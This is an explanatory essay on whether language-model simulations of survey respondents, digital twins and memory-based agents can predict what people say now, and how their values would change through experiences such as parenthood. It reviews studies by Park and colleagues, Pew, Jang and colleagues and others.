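# Can language-model simulations of people show how a person's values would change?

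## What is a simulated person, and what is it being asked to reveal about values?

A simulated person is a language model set up to answer questions as a given person, or a given kind of person, would. Psychologists, economists, political scientists and market researchers use them to test questionnaires and to estimate how a population might react to something before asking real respondents. Most of this work concerns opinions people already hold. It would be harder to show how someone's values would change through an experience they have not had, such as emigrating or having a first child. Whether a simulation could do this depends partly on how good the models are and partly on what counts as a value, which survey researchers, economists and philosophers tend to define differently.

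### Language models and the people they simulate

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) likens it to a search engine's autocomplete on a much greater scale. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) illustrate what good prediction requires with a short story that a model from the AI company Anthropic completed. Linda wants a job reference from a former colleague, David, who is secretly after the same job, and David writes a lukewarm one. To continue such a story plausibly, the model has to represent what David wants and what Linda does not know. Marks and colleagues conclude that training on prediction leaves a model able to simulate a great many characters. They describe the helpful assistant in commercial products as one of these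 characters, refined by further training, but are unsure how complete this account is. Survey research relies only on the first of these claims, since a program that can continue a text in many voices can also continue a questionnaire in the voice of a respondent.

Marks and colleagues call the simulated character a persona. Researchers who simulate respondents usually use the word to mean the description of a person that they give the model, which is the sense used here. A persona may be a line of demographic facts or a full interview transcript. The researcher supplies it with the question, and the model predicts how such a person would answer.

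Some simulated people are used together to represent a group. A silicon sample is a set of simulated survey respondents, and researchers usually make one by varying details such as age, gender and income from one respondent to the next, as *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes. A profile such as "woman, 34, nurse, lives in a city" doesn't describe a particular person, so the test of a silicon sample is whether its answers, taken together, look like those of a human sample.

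A digital twin, by contrast, simulates one real individual from that person's own data. This can include past behaviour, earlier survey answers or open-ended reflections, according to *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026). In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel and scored them on 183 questions, having withheld the participants' answers from the twins. Researchers can check a twin's answers against those of the person it simulates, which they cannot do for a single member of a silicon sample.

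A study can use the two approaches on the same participants. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 U.S. adults for about two hours each. For every participant, they compared simulations given only demographic facts with ones given the interview, survey answers, or both.

### Attitudes, choices and values

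Suppose Ines, a 34-year-old nurse without children, says in a survey that family should come before work. Her answer is a stated attitude, which is what a person says in response to a survey or interview question. The following month, she cancels a week at her parents' house to take extra shifts. Economists who infer preferences from choices would call this choice a revealed preference. Hawkins (2025), in *Stating the revealed preferences of choice*, notes that analysts commonly treat revealed preferences as the gold standard and stated ones as a fallback when nothing better is available.

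Contrary to that view, the shifts don't necessarily show that Ines's answer misstated her values. She may have taken them to pay for her father's care, because she is saving for a child, or because she finds it hard to refuse her manager. A choice is evidence about what someone cares about, but it needs as much interpretation as an answer does.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic values underlies much survey work, distinguishes values from attitudes, which usually concern a specific action, object or situation (Schwartz, 2022). Values hold across situations and serve as standards for judging them. People also rank their values. Almost any act bears on more than one value, so behaviour reflects a trade-off. The extra shifts, for example, might serve achievement, security or benevolence while working against another of the three. A value is what a person treats as worth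 wanting or doing across situations, and stated attitudes and choices are both evidence of it. To find out what Ines values, one would want to see how she answers and acts in many settings, especially when two things she cares about conflict. Asking her directly has limits because, in Schwartz's account, people are rarely aware of their values until such a conflict arises.

A simulation can also become much better at predicting what people say without becoming better at predicting what they do. Park and colleagues had their participants play five economic games with real money at stake, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share. Interviews and survey answers made the simulations much better at predicting what participants said about politics, religion and family, but did not improve predictions of their choices in the games. The average error for the games was 0.29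 with the most detailed personas and 0.27 with demographic facts alone, compared with 0.21 when participants' own choices two weeks later served as the prediction. Five short games are, however, a narrow sample of human conduct.

### Experiences that change what a person cares about

The philosopher L. A. Paul introduced the term "transformative experience" in a 2014 book of that name. *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019) defines such an experience by what the person comes to know (the epistemic part) and what the person comes to care about (the personal part).

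An experience is epistemically transformative when it is of a kind new to the person and they can learn what it is like only by having it. No description can convey light blue to someone who has never seen colour, for example. Once people have had the experience, they can also imagine situations involving it that they could not properly imagine before. An experience is personally transformative when it changes a core preference or how someone defines the kind of person they are. Paul uses the term "transformative experience" only for experiences that are transformative in both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* gives the example of tasting Vegemite for the first time, which is probably only epistemically transformative.

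Parenthood is Paul's main case. Ines can read about it, question her friends and look up how often new parents report joy or strain. On Paul's account, she still cannot know what being a parent will be like for her, including what it will be like to care about a particular child more than about herself. Learning this changes her preferences. Some parents get roughly what they expected, some find that the balance of joy and difficulty does not suit them, and others are surprised but change in ways that lead them to welcome the result.

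Whether an experience is transformative depends on the person's history. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman objected that someone who has raised a much younger sibling may already know a good deal about parenthood. According to the encyclopedia entry, Paul replied that for such a person the transformation may have happened earlier. The same event could therefore be transformative for one person but not for another with an identical demographic profile.

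### Working out what someone would value

Value extrapolation means working out what a person would value under better conditions, such as more knowledge, reflection or experience. In moral philosophy the idea goes back to ideal-advisor theories. According to these theories, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of work by the philosopher Connie Rosati, what is good for a person is what she would want for her own life if she fully and vividly understood her circumstances and the lives open to her. An essay on the forum LessWrong by crazy88 and another contributor traces versions of the idea from Henry Sidgwick in 1874 to Peter Railton in 1986. It also explains why the theories use an advisor. A fully informed Ines would not want to look up the cinema times, because she would already know them, so the useful question is what she would advise the actual Ines to do.

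Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, applied a similar idea to machines in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that a very powerful AI should be guided by what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", to the extent that people's extrapolated wishes agree. In his simplest case, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If that one belief were corrected, Fred would obviously want box B. Yudkowsky uses two terms to explain why other cases are harder. "Distance" is how difficult it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now, and "spread" is how unpredictable the extrapolation becomes. Telling Ines that the extra shifts pay less than she thought corrects a mistaken belief, as in Fred's case. Working out what she would want after ten years as a mother may involve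 a great deal of both distance and spread.

The LessWrong essay also distinguishes an idealised agent from an extrapolated one. An idealised agent has been improved in some respect, for example by perfect reasoning. An extrapolated agent is the person as they would be after certain changes or experiences, and need not be ideal. A simulation of Ines as a mother would be an extrapolated Ines. She would have experienced motherhood, but she might also be tired and short of money. Even an accurate simulation of her priorities would not settle whether they should have any authority over the present Ines's decision.

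### Four targets of rising difficulty

A claim that a simulation "predicts people" may refer to any of four targets:

1. What a population says now: for instance, what share of nurses agree that family should come before work.
2. What this person says now: whether Ines agrees.
3. What this person would say after a known kind of change: how Ines would answer after a year on part-time hours, where researchers have questioned other people before and after the same change.
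4. What this person would come to value through an experience never had: what Ines would treat as worth wanting if she became a mother.

A simulation can match a population's overall answers while getting many of its members wrong. If 60 of 100 nurses agree with the statement, a simulation that assigns "agree" to 60 of them at random will match the total exactly but will, on average, be right about only 52 of the nurses. Answering "agree" for everybody would be right about 60. In real data from the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, Park and colleagues found that giving everyone the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. Simulations based on demographic facts were right 60.4% of the time, and those based on both interview and survey answers were right 72.8% of the time.

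People are not perfectly consistent either. When participants were asked the same questions two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time, a figure called test-retest agreement. Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by this figure to get its normalised accuracy, which is about 0.92 for the richest simulations. Always guessing the most common answer, which requires no information about the individual, would score 0.75 on that scale. A better test of Ines's twin is whether it predicts her deviation, the difference between her answer to a question and the average human answer (the item mean). Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found overall accuracies of 68% to 72% across 17 tasks. But the correlations between twins' and humans' answers to the same item were mostly below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than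 a random baseline.

A model can predict Ines's present answers without representing what would change them, because attitudes come in clusters and it can infer one from the others. This becomes a problem when a researcher edits the persona. Zhang and Ma, drawing on earlier work by Gui and Toubia, warn that changing one attribute can change others. If a persona is described as 65, the model may also answer as though that person were retired, in poorer health and on a different income. If Ines is rewritten as a part-time nurse, the model may answer as though she already had children. The simulated difference would then mix the effect of shorter hours with the effects of everything else that changed.

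Zhang and Ma also tested whether the models were sensitive to time. They built twins of participants in a survey that ran in waves through the COVID-19 pandemic, and varied what they told the models about the date, the state of the pandemic and current events. For three of the four models, accuracy hardly changed; with DeepSeek V4-Flash it stayed between 0.765 and 0.770. The models usually recognised the dates and events, but this did not improve their predictions. The result suggests that the models are not very sensitive to time but does not prove it, since accuracy would also stay flat if the participants' own answers depended little on the date.

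Another obstacle would remain however good the models became, because nobody can observe how a change affects one person's answers. That effect is the difference between what the person would answer with the change and without it, and that person can live through only one of the two. Researchers instead compare groups, which gives an average effect. But the average would be zero if half the group moved up one point and the other half moved down one point, and a simulation in which nobody changed would match that average exactly.

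Parenthood is common, and surveys that follow the same people for years can record what they said before and after it, so a forecast of Ines's later survey answers could draw on those records. A forecast of her values needs more evidence. The same answer ("family comes first") may express a mild preference before the birth and a settled priority afterwards, and a researcher could tell the two apart only from her conduct across many situations. Her persona contains only what she has said and done as someone without children. If Paul is right that people form new priorities from what they learn through the experience itself, that record lacks what would produce the change. The model has to fill the gap from other parents' accounts, and those parents did not all change in the same way.

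## How is a simulated person built, and how does it produce an answer?

Ways of building a simulated person differ mainly in how much text about someone the language model receives and who wrote it. Some researchers also train the model further on real people's answers, and some give it a memory that is added to as simulated events happen.

### What the model receives about a person

The shortest personas contain only demographic facts. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) credits the idea of "silicon samples" to Argyle and colleagues, who simulated survey respondents this way in their 2023 paper *Out of One, Many*. For their demographic simulations, Park and colleagues similarly wrote each persona as a few first-person sentences giving the participant's political ideology, party, race, gender and age. A persona of this kind for Ines would leave out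 her nursing, her parents and the extra shifts. Another woman with the same five facts would get an identical persona, so the two simulations' answers could differ only through chance variation in the model's output.

The participants also wrote personas, short paragraphs describing themselves as they might to a stranger. One 20-year-old New Yorker mentioned coming from a working middle-class family, liking sports and nature, and living with both parents and a younger sister. These personas are more individual than demographic profiles, but they did not make the simulations more accurate on the General Social Survey. One possible reason is that people choose what to include. The 20-year-old didn't mention politics, which the demographic profile always covers and many of the survey's questions are about.

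A survey record gives the model much more information about a person. Twin-2K-500 is a public dataset that Toubia and colleagues collected from about 2,000 Americans in four rounds, which took each person an average of 145 minutes in total. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built a simulated "twin" of each participant by placing the person's whole record in the prompt, the text that the model reads before answering. Each record holds answers to over 500 questions and runs to about 128,000 characters. More than half of the questions (279) come from personality tests, and another 85 measure cognitive abilities. The rest cover reasoning biases, responses to prices, economic preferences and demographics. The records contain detail about temperament and reasoning but little about how the person's life has gone. Peng and colleagues also tested an "empty persona",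 a prompt with no personal information, to see how the model answers by default.

Researchers can sometimes use existing survey data. The German panel that Kinzinger and Hartmann used holds more than 900 questions and answers per respondent from 2023 alone. They ranked the questions by how widely people's answers varied, because a question that nearly everyone answers alike reveals little about any one person. The twins became more accurate as they received more of the ranked questions, but the last quarter improved accuracy only slightly. For all three models tested, the full list of raw questions and answers worked better than a narrative summary of it.

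The most detailed personas come from interviews. Park and colleagues built an AI interviewer that followed a shortened version of the script from the American Voices Project, a study of life in the United States. They chose a script written by others so that they could not tailor it to the questions they would later use to test the simulations.

The AI interviewer used one program to read each of the 99 scripted questions aloud and another to transcribe the reply. A language model, GPT-4o, then used the most recent part of the conversation and running notes on the participant to either produce a follow-up question or move on, within a time limit for each topic. It might ask a participant who recalled enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire about particular trails, but "I am a dentist" needed no follow-up. On average, an interview included about 82 follow-up questions and 6,491 words from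 the participant. In a pilot with 35 interviews, simulations based on transcripts of AI-led interviews predicted survey answers as accurately as simulations based on transcripts of human-led ones.

The script begins with the participant's life story, which is allotted about ten minutes. It later covers family, work, health, money, politics, religion, and a crossroads where the person's choice helped to define who they are. The last question, "What do you value the most in your life?", has a limit of 80 seconds, so most of the information about a person's values in a transcript has to come from their answers to other questions.

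### From a transcript to an answer

Park and colleagues sent the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 a short instruction to answer "exactly as this person would", followed by the participant's interview or other data, and then up to four survey questions with their answer options. The model had to return one of the listed options word for word.

The researchers put each group of survey questions in a new prompt that started from the same transcript and included nothing from earlier groups. In the experiments, however, they added what the simulation had already read and chosen. When they ran the interview-based simulations of 200 participants twice, the simulations gave the same answer 96% of the time, far more often than the participants themselves did after two weeks. A simulated answer is thus close to a fixed interpretation of the transcript and does not show the range of answers the person might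 give on different days.

Sometimes the answer to a survey question is already in the interview transcript, and the model only has to find it. Park and colleagues call this direct retrieval. For example, a participant who told the interviewer about arguing with a manager that week has already answered a survey question about whether they have a supervisor at work. The answer can also come from a reply about a different topic. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, a participant who was asked about health replied that they were too ill to work, which also answers a question about employment.

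Suppose the transcript never mentions a manager, but the participant says they are enrolled in school. The model can combine this with the general knowledge that full-time students often have no job and that someone without a job has no supervisor. It therefore answers "no". This inference can be wrong, because plenty of students work in the evenings.

Some inferences go further beyond the transcript than others. A participant who says they rarely miss an election very probably voted in 2016. Predicting someone's view of the death penalty from the statement that they are "very liberal or progressive" is much less certain, because it assumes they hold the typical liberal view. That is a reasonable guess, but it would be wrong for a liberal who supports the death penalty.

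To find out how often each process was possible, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of 200 participants alongside the 150 survey questions used for scoring. They had already removed 27 questions that nearly duplicated ones in the interview. For the average participant, the transcript stated the answer to 10.5% of the remaining questions, and it either stated the answer or gave a reasonable basis for inferring it in 41.4% of them. The second figure depends on what counts as a reasonable basis, and the same model made that judgement and produced the simulated answers.

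The coverage was also uneven:

| Type of survey question | Answer stated in the transcript | Answer stated or inferable |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour | 32% | 70% |
| Self-descriptions | 16% | 72% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 2% | 26% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 1% | 24% |

Social and moral attitudes are probably the closest of these to values, and the transcripts helped least with them. No participant said in the transcripts how they would play the economic games, and the model found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases.

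On questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied, the interview-based simulations were about five percentage points more accurate than the demographic ones, so retrieval and clear inference do not explain all of the benefit of an interview. Park and colleagues do not establish the cause. One plausible explanation is that many weak cues together help the model place the participant among people with similar attitudes.

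### How much of the interview matters

Park and colleagues tested this by deleting parts of the transcripts. They removed a random 80% of each participant's exchanges with the interviewer, equivalent to 96 minutes of a two-hour interview, and ran the simulations again. Accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Simulations given a fifth of the interview kept about three quarters of the accuracy gain that the full interview provided over demographic facts alone.

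In another test, a language model reduced each interview to bullet points, which kept the facts but removed most of the participant's own wording. Accuracy was 68.7%, so nearly all of the advantage remained. The simulations seem to depend much more on what people said than on how they said it. In the German study, a summary did worse than the full record, but that record was a list of survey answers, which is already condensed. A long interview contains repetition that a summary can safely drop.

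The 80% result has at least two possible explanations. The interviews may be so repetitive that a fifth of the material contains most of the important facts. Or the model may need only a modest amount of information to infer what sort of person the interviewee is, after which further details rarely change its answers. Park and colleagues suggest something like the second explanation, but their test cannot distinguish between the two.

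Average accuracy can fall only slightly even when the deleted details are important to understanding a person. Suppose Ines took the extra shifts to pay for her father's care and mentioned this once in her interview. Deleting that exchange might not change any of her twin's answers to 150 general questions, but it would remove the best explanation of why she put work before a visit to her parents.

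Park and colleagues also converted each interview transcript into numbers representing its content and trained a conventional statistical program to predict survey answers from them. It was right 61.6% of the time, no better than the same kind of program using five demographic facts. At least with this method, the interviews improved predictions only when they were given to a language model as text.

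### Training a model on human answers

The methods so far put information about a person in the prompt and leave the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which changes its weights, the numerical settings that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer.

Two prominent models, Centaur and SOCRATES, were trained on very large collections of human responses. According to Kinzinger and Hartmann, Binz and colleagues made Centaur by fine-tuning an open model from Meta on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur improved predictions for participants it had not been trained on and worked on new tasks. Kolluri and colleagues took a similar approach with SOCRATES, using 2.9 million responses from 210 social-science experiments. Imam reports that its predicted distributions of answers in unseen studies were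 26% closer to the human distributions than the original model's were. Both projects teach a model how people in general respond, rather than building it around one person's history.

One argument for this approach is that the training behind commercial chat assistants may make them worse at imitating people. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite later work by Binz and colleagues, which found that such training made several families of models behave less like humans. In those tests, giving an ordinary chat model a persona did not improve its predictions of individuals.

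A model can also be fine-tuned without individual records. Imam trained one on more than 12 million published results for population groups in about 40 European countries, and founded the company that sells it. The model starts from a reference, such as the national result, and predicts how far a group differs from it. It could estimate how Spanish women in their thirties would answer a question, but it has no information that would distinguish Ines from other women in that group.

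Park and colleagues combined fine-tuning with personal data. They used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with about 27 billion weights, and trained an add-on equal to 0.43% of its size. Each training example paired a participant's interview and survey record with the participant's real answers. They divided the participants into five groups and always tested the model on people whose data had not been used to train it.

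Fine-tuning raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2% when the prompt included both interviews and surveys. A version trained and tested with demographic facts alone reached 62.2%. Fine-tuning on other people's answers therefore helped most when the model also had detailed information about the person whose answer it was predicting.

The fine-tuned model made this gain after learning from hundreds of other people's answers to the same questions it was tested on, so researchers with a new question would first have to ask it of many real people. For a forecast about Ines, they would have to survey people before and after they became parents, and the model would have to infer from her record which of them she most resembled.

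### Agents with a growing memory

A twin built from a transcript stays as it was on the day of the interview. To simulate an experience, researchers would want a simulated person whose answers depend on what has happened to them since the interview. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) built characters of this kind, although they were invented and not based on real people. They placed 25 in Smallville, a simulated town resembling the video game The Sims, where the characters went to work, talked to each other and made plans. In the best-known episode, the researchers gave one character the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, invitations spread through the town, and five characters turned up at the right time.

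Each character began as a paragraph of description, which the program split into separate memories. The program then added a sentence for everything the character did or noticed, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries". The researchers call this list the memory stream. It soon became too long for the language model to read in full, so the program had to select memories from it.

Whenever a character needed to act or speak, the program gave every memory a score:

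score = recency + importance + relevance

A memory's recency score falls by 0.5% for each simulated hour since the program last used it. The language model rates the memory's importance from 1 to 10 when the program creates it. The model rated cleaning a room 2 and asking someone out on a date 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The program puts all three scores on a scale from 0 to 1, adds them up, and passes the highest-scoring memories to the model.

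Retrieval alone produced some shallow behaviour. When the researchers asked a student character called Klaus whom he would choose to spend an hour with, he named Wolfgang, a neighbour he met often but only in passing. They therefore added a step called reflection. Whenever enough important events had accumulated, which happened two or three times a day, the program gave the model the 100 latest memories, and the model generated three questions about them. The program then retrieved memories relevant to each question, and the model used them to write more general conclusions, such as that Klaus was dedicated to his research. The program added these conclusions to the memory stream, where later reflections could use them. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

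This design looks promising for simulating experience because a researcher could load Ines's interview as her first memories, then ask her the same questions before and after adding a year of events that follow the birth of a child. Any new priorities would come from the added events, without the researcher having to write "family now comes first" into the persona.

However, the language model would supply much of what Ines is supposed to learn from the experience. It would rate the importance of a sleepless night or a first smile, and write the conclusion Ines draws from them. Its weights would stay the same, so only its input text would change. If the simulated Ines came to put her daughter before her work, this might simply reflect what the model had learned about mothers from other people's writing.

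The Smallville tests cannot show whether that matters, because Park and colleagues asked whether the characters were believable. There was no real Klaus to compare the character with, so they could not test whether he changed as a particular person would have. They also found that characters sometimes failed to retrieve the right memory or embellished what had happened.

The later interview study moved away from this design. Its first version, built with GPT-4o, stored each participant's data as memories and added reflections that the model wrote in the roles of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer. Park and colleagues dropped these reflections when they switched to Claude Opus 5.5, because they made no difference to its performance. A good model with the plain transcript was enough to predict what people say now. The study did not try to simulate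 change, so this result is little evidence of whether memory and reflection would help with that.

### What no input contains

None of these inputs, however detailed, can include a record of Ines after the birth of a child she has not yet had. A panel survey that had followed her for ten years might show how her answers shifted when she left home or changed jobs. That would be evidence of how she responds to change, but not of how she would respond to having this child.

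The interview script asks people to imagine themselves a few years from now and say what they hope for. Ines might describe the mother she expects to be, and her twin could repeat that description accurately, but it would still be a forecast by someone who has not yet become a mother.

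## Do simulated samples reproduce what populations say?

What a population says now is the easiest of the four targets, and researchers have tested silicon samples against it since 2023. Simulated averages sometimes come close to human ones, particularly on questions that pollsters ask often. But individual simulated answers usually vary much less than human answers, and they often combine in ways that human answers do not.

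### The first claim and an early critique

Argyle and colleagues first argued for silicon samples using GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They wrote personas based on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running US survey, and compared the model's answers with those in the survey. According to *AI-generated survey data*, a set of online notes on this research, simulated and human vote choices correlated at 0.90 to 0.94, but the method failed for independents. Most Americans vote for the party they identify with, so a person's vote is often easy to predict from a persona that includes their party.

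Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* that Argyle and colleagues compared overall patterns and did not check whether each simulated answer matched the real answer of the person behind the persona. Argyle and colleagues' hardest test used 11 of a respondent's answers to predict a twelfth, but even there they judged the model on the overall pattern.

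In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues ran a similar comparison with ChatGPT 3.5, using questions about how warmly people feel towards various groups. Wang (2026) summarises their main findings in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*. The simulated answers varied less than the human ones, a problem known as variance compression, and they changed with the wording of the prompt. The links between personal traits and attitudes were also unreliable. According to the online notes, 48% of the coefficients describing these links were wrong, with the sign reversed in 32% of cases. A reversed sign could mean, for example, that older people felt warmer towards a group in the simulation but cooler in the survey.

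Both studies used models that are now far out of date, so their results say little about what current models can do.

### Averages and group differences in newer tests

The Pew Research Center, a large US polling organisation, published its own test of simulated surveys in September 2026. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulations estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Pew also says that simulated samples understate how much people disagree.

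A single error can make a sample both exaggerate differences between groups and understate disagreement within them. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans agree with a statement, and a model gives every member of a party that party's most common answer. The 20-point gap between the parties becomes a 100-point gap, and all disagreement within each party disappears. If 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans agree, the same error makes everyone agree, which erases a real difference between the parties.

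Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models understated group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others, and they rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. Their answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. The models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. In *Necessary for What?* (2026), models reproduced differences in people's circumstances but shrank or reversed differences in their attitudes, especially differences by religion and ethnic origin, where one might expect values to differ.

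Simulations seem to be more accurate on familiar questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns tested simulations for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. The simulations came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, but were off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Models may do well on familiar questions partly because their training text contains many published polls. Raising the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A larger sample reduces random error, but not error that all the simulated respondents share.

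Accurate overall results can also hide large errors for subgroups. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes earlier work in which simulated results for frequently asked political questions were within four points of the human results overall. Errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest.

Wang's own study suggests that some of the apparent accuracy comes from telling the model which country a respondent lives in. Wang simulated respondents to the European Social Survey in 30 countries and compared the simulated and real country averages on 42 questions. When the personas contained only gender, age and birth year, the median correlation across the questions was -0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, but adding more facts about the respondent brought no consistent improvement. Averaging the human results from neighbouring countries estimated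 a country's answers more accurately than any of the simulations did. The simulated answers of a Spanish nurse such as Ines might therefore depend more on "Spain" than on most of the other facts in her profile. However, Wang used small models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and larger ones may make better use of the details.

### How much variety remains

*The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* tests for variance compression in a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The human data came from 2,012 participants in Singapore in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. The model simulated each participant 30 times from 14 demographic facts. It answered eight questions about the effects of immigration and 19 about whether acts such as divorce or tax evasion can be justified.

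The simulated averages were moderately accurate, missing the human averages by about 0.4 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from their average. However, the simulated answers varied much less than the human answers, with a standard deviation only about 24% as large.

The results for five of the moral questions show how this looks in practice. Answers ran from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

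| Act | Human average | Simulated average | Human standard deviation | Simulated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 2.99 | 2.08 |
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.02 | 2.86 | 1.24 |
| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 | 2.99 | 0.64 |
| Parents beating children | 3.33 | 2.94 | 2.48 | 0.48 |
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 |

On the death penalty, the simulated average was fairly close to the human one, but Singaporeans' answers ranged widely, whereas nearly all the simulated answers were near the middle of the scale. On benefits fraud, practically every simulated person answered "never justifiable". The model preserved the most variety on homosexuality, which the paper attributes to the model recognising that the issue is still morally disputed in Singapore.

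Some of the variation that simulations lose may not reflect real differences in values. A few people in any survey misread the scale or answer carelessly, which could explain part of the spread in human answers to questions such as whether terrorism is justifiable. That explanation is much less plausible for divorce or the death penalty, on which people are known to disagree.

### Matching the answers without matching the people

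A silicon sample could reproduce the average and spread of answers to every question and still combine those answers in ways that real people don't. Suppose researchers ask 100 people whether religion is important to them and whether divorce can be justified. Fifty answer "yes" and then "no", and the other fifty answer "no" and then "yes". A program that chose each answer by tossing a coin would match the 50–50 split on both questions, but about half of its simulated people would give a pair of answers that none of the 100 real people gave.

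Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a measure of this problem called the respondent coverage gap. They treated each respondent's answers to 100 questions as a point and measured the distance from each human to the most similar simulated respondent. They took the 95th percentile of these distances, which measures how badly the sample covers the people it represents worst, and divided it by the same figure for distances between human respondents. A score of 1 means that the simulated sample covers the population as well as another human sample would, and higher scores mean worse coverage.

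They tested six models on US data from the World Values Survey:

| Source of the simulated respondents | Respondent coverage gap |
|---|---|
| A separate sample of real people | 1.00 |
| A statistical model that reproduces links between pairs of questions | 1.04 |
| Answers drawn independently from the human results for each question | 1.16 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 |

The language models did worse than a method that treats each answer as independent of the others. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the two statistical methods to the same human answers used for scoring. They therefore also adjusted the language models' answers to match the human results on each question. This reduced the models' scores to between 1.13 and 1.15, still well above the score for real people. More capable models and longer answer histories sometimes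 helped, but no version did as well as the statistical model that reproduced links between pairs of questions.

Some models simulated mostly typical respondents, leaving unusual people without a close match. Others, particularly on a second survey about politics, produced combinations of answers far from those of any real respondent. Both failures are serious problems for studying values, because a person's values include how their priorities fit together.

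### Why the answers lose variety

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) propose an explanation in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. A model may have fairly accurate information about how opinion is divided but be unable to reproduce that division when it answers as one person at a time.

They measure the error with total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to another option for two sets of results to match. To calculate it, one adds up the differences between the two sets for each option and halves the total:

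total variation distance = ½ × Σ |human share − simulated share|

Suppose 50% of people agree with a statement, 30% are neutral and 20% disagree, while the simulated shares are 80%, 20% and 0%. The differences are 30, 10 and 20 points, which add up to 60. Half of that is 30 points, so the distance is 0.30.

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose option A with a probability of 70% and option B with a probability of 30%. It chose A in all 200 separate attempts, but when they asked it to describe the distribution in a single answer, it correctly gave 70% and 30%. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of attempts.

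They then used 100 questions from Pew surveys. In the usual silicon-sampling method, GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different personas, and the total variation distance from the human results was 0.46. When the researchers instead asked the model to estimate what share of the population would choose each option, the distance fell to 0.22. Matching the personas more closely to the survey respondents did not help. In a smaller test with repeated questions, 57% of persona-question pairs produced the same answer all 50 times, although many different people would fit each persona.

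Jang and colleagues trace much of the problem to instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. They compared three families of models before and after this training on tasks that required sampling from a stated distribution. The average distance from the stated distribution was about 0.20 before the training and between 0.34 and 0.54 after it. In another family, the error grew at every stage of instruction tuning. Additional training on ordinary text and code did not increase it. Instruction tuning may increase the error because it rewards a model for giving the single best answer, which is useful in an assistant but not in a simulated population.

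Instruction tuning is probably only part of the explanation. The models sampled imperfectly even before it, and the before-and-after comparisons used fairly small models. Varying the order of the answer options and the wording of the question from one persona to the next partly corrects the problem, and reduced the distance on the Pew questions from 0.46 to 0.36.

Asking the model directly for the population's distribution was more accurate, but that method doesn't simulate individual people. It can estimate how many nurses put family before work, but it doesn't produce a simulated nurse for researchers to question further or take through a simulated experience.

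### More favourable results

Other prediction methods also compress variance, not just language models. Ku and colleagues used a 2024 election survey of 1,206 people in Taiwan to compare three language models with a random forest, a conventional statistical method that combines many decision trees. The language models received five demographic facts about each person, the person's answers to 28 questions, and the overall distribution of answers to the 14 questions they had to predict.

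The best language model was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always guessing the most common answer. The random forest was right 58.3% of the time, but it had the advantage of training on about 960 other respondents' answers to the same questions. The standard deviations of the three language models' answers were 67%, 84% and 85% of the human standard deviation, and the random forest's was 72%.

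The result for the random forest suggests that some compression comes from the task itself. If the available information gives everyone in a group a 60% chance of answering "yes", the best guess for each of them is "yes", so everyone is predicted to answer "yes", including the 40% who would answer "no". Any method that always makes the best guess has this problem when there is little information about the individual.

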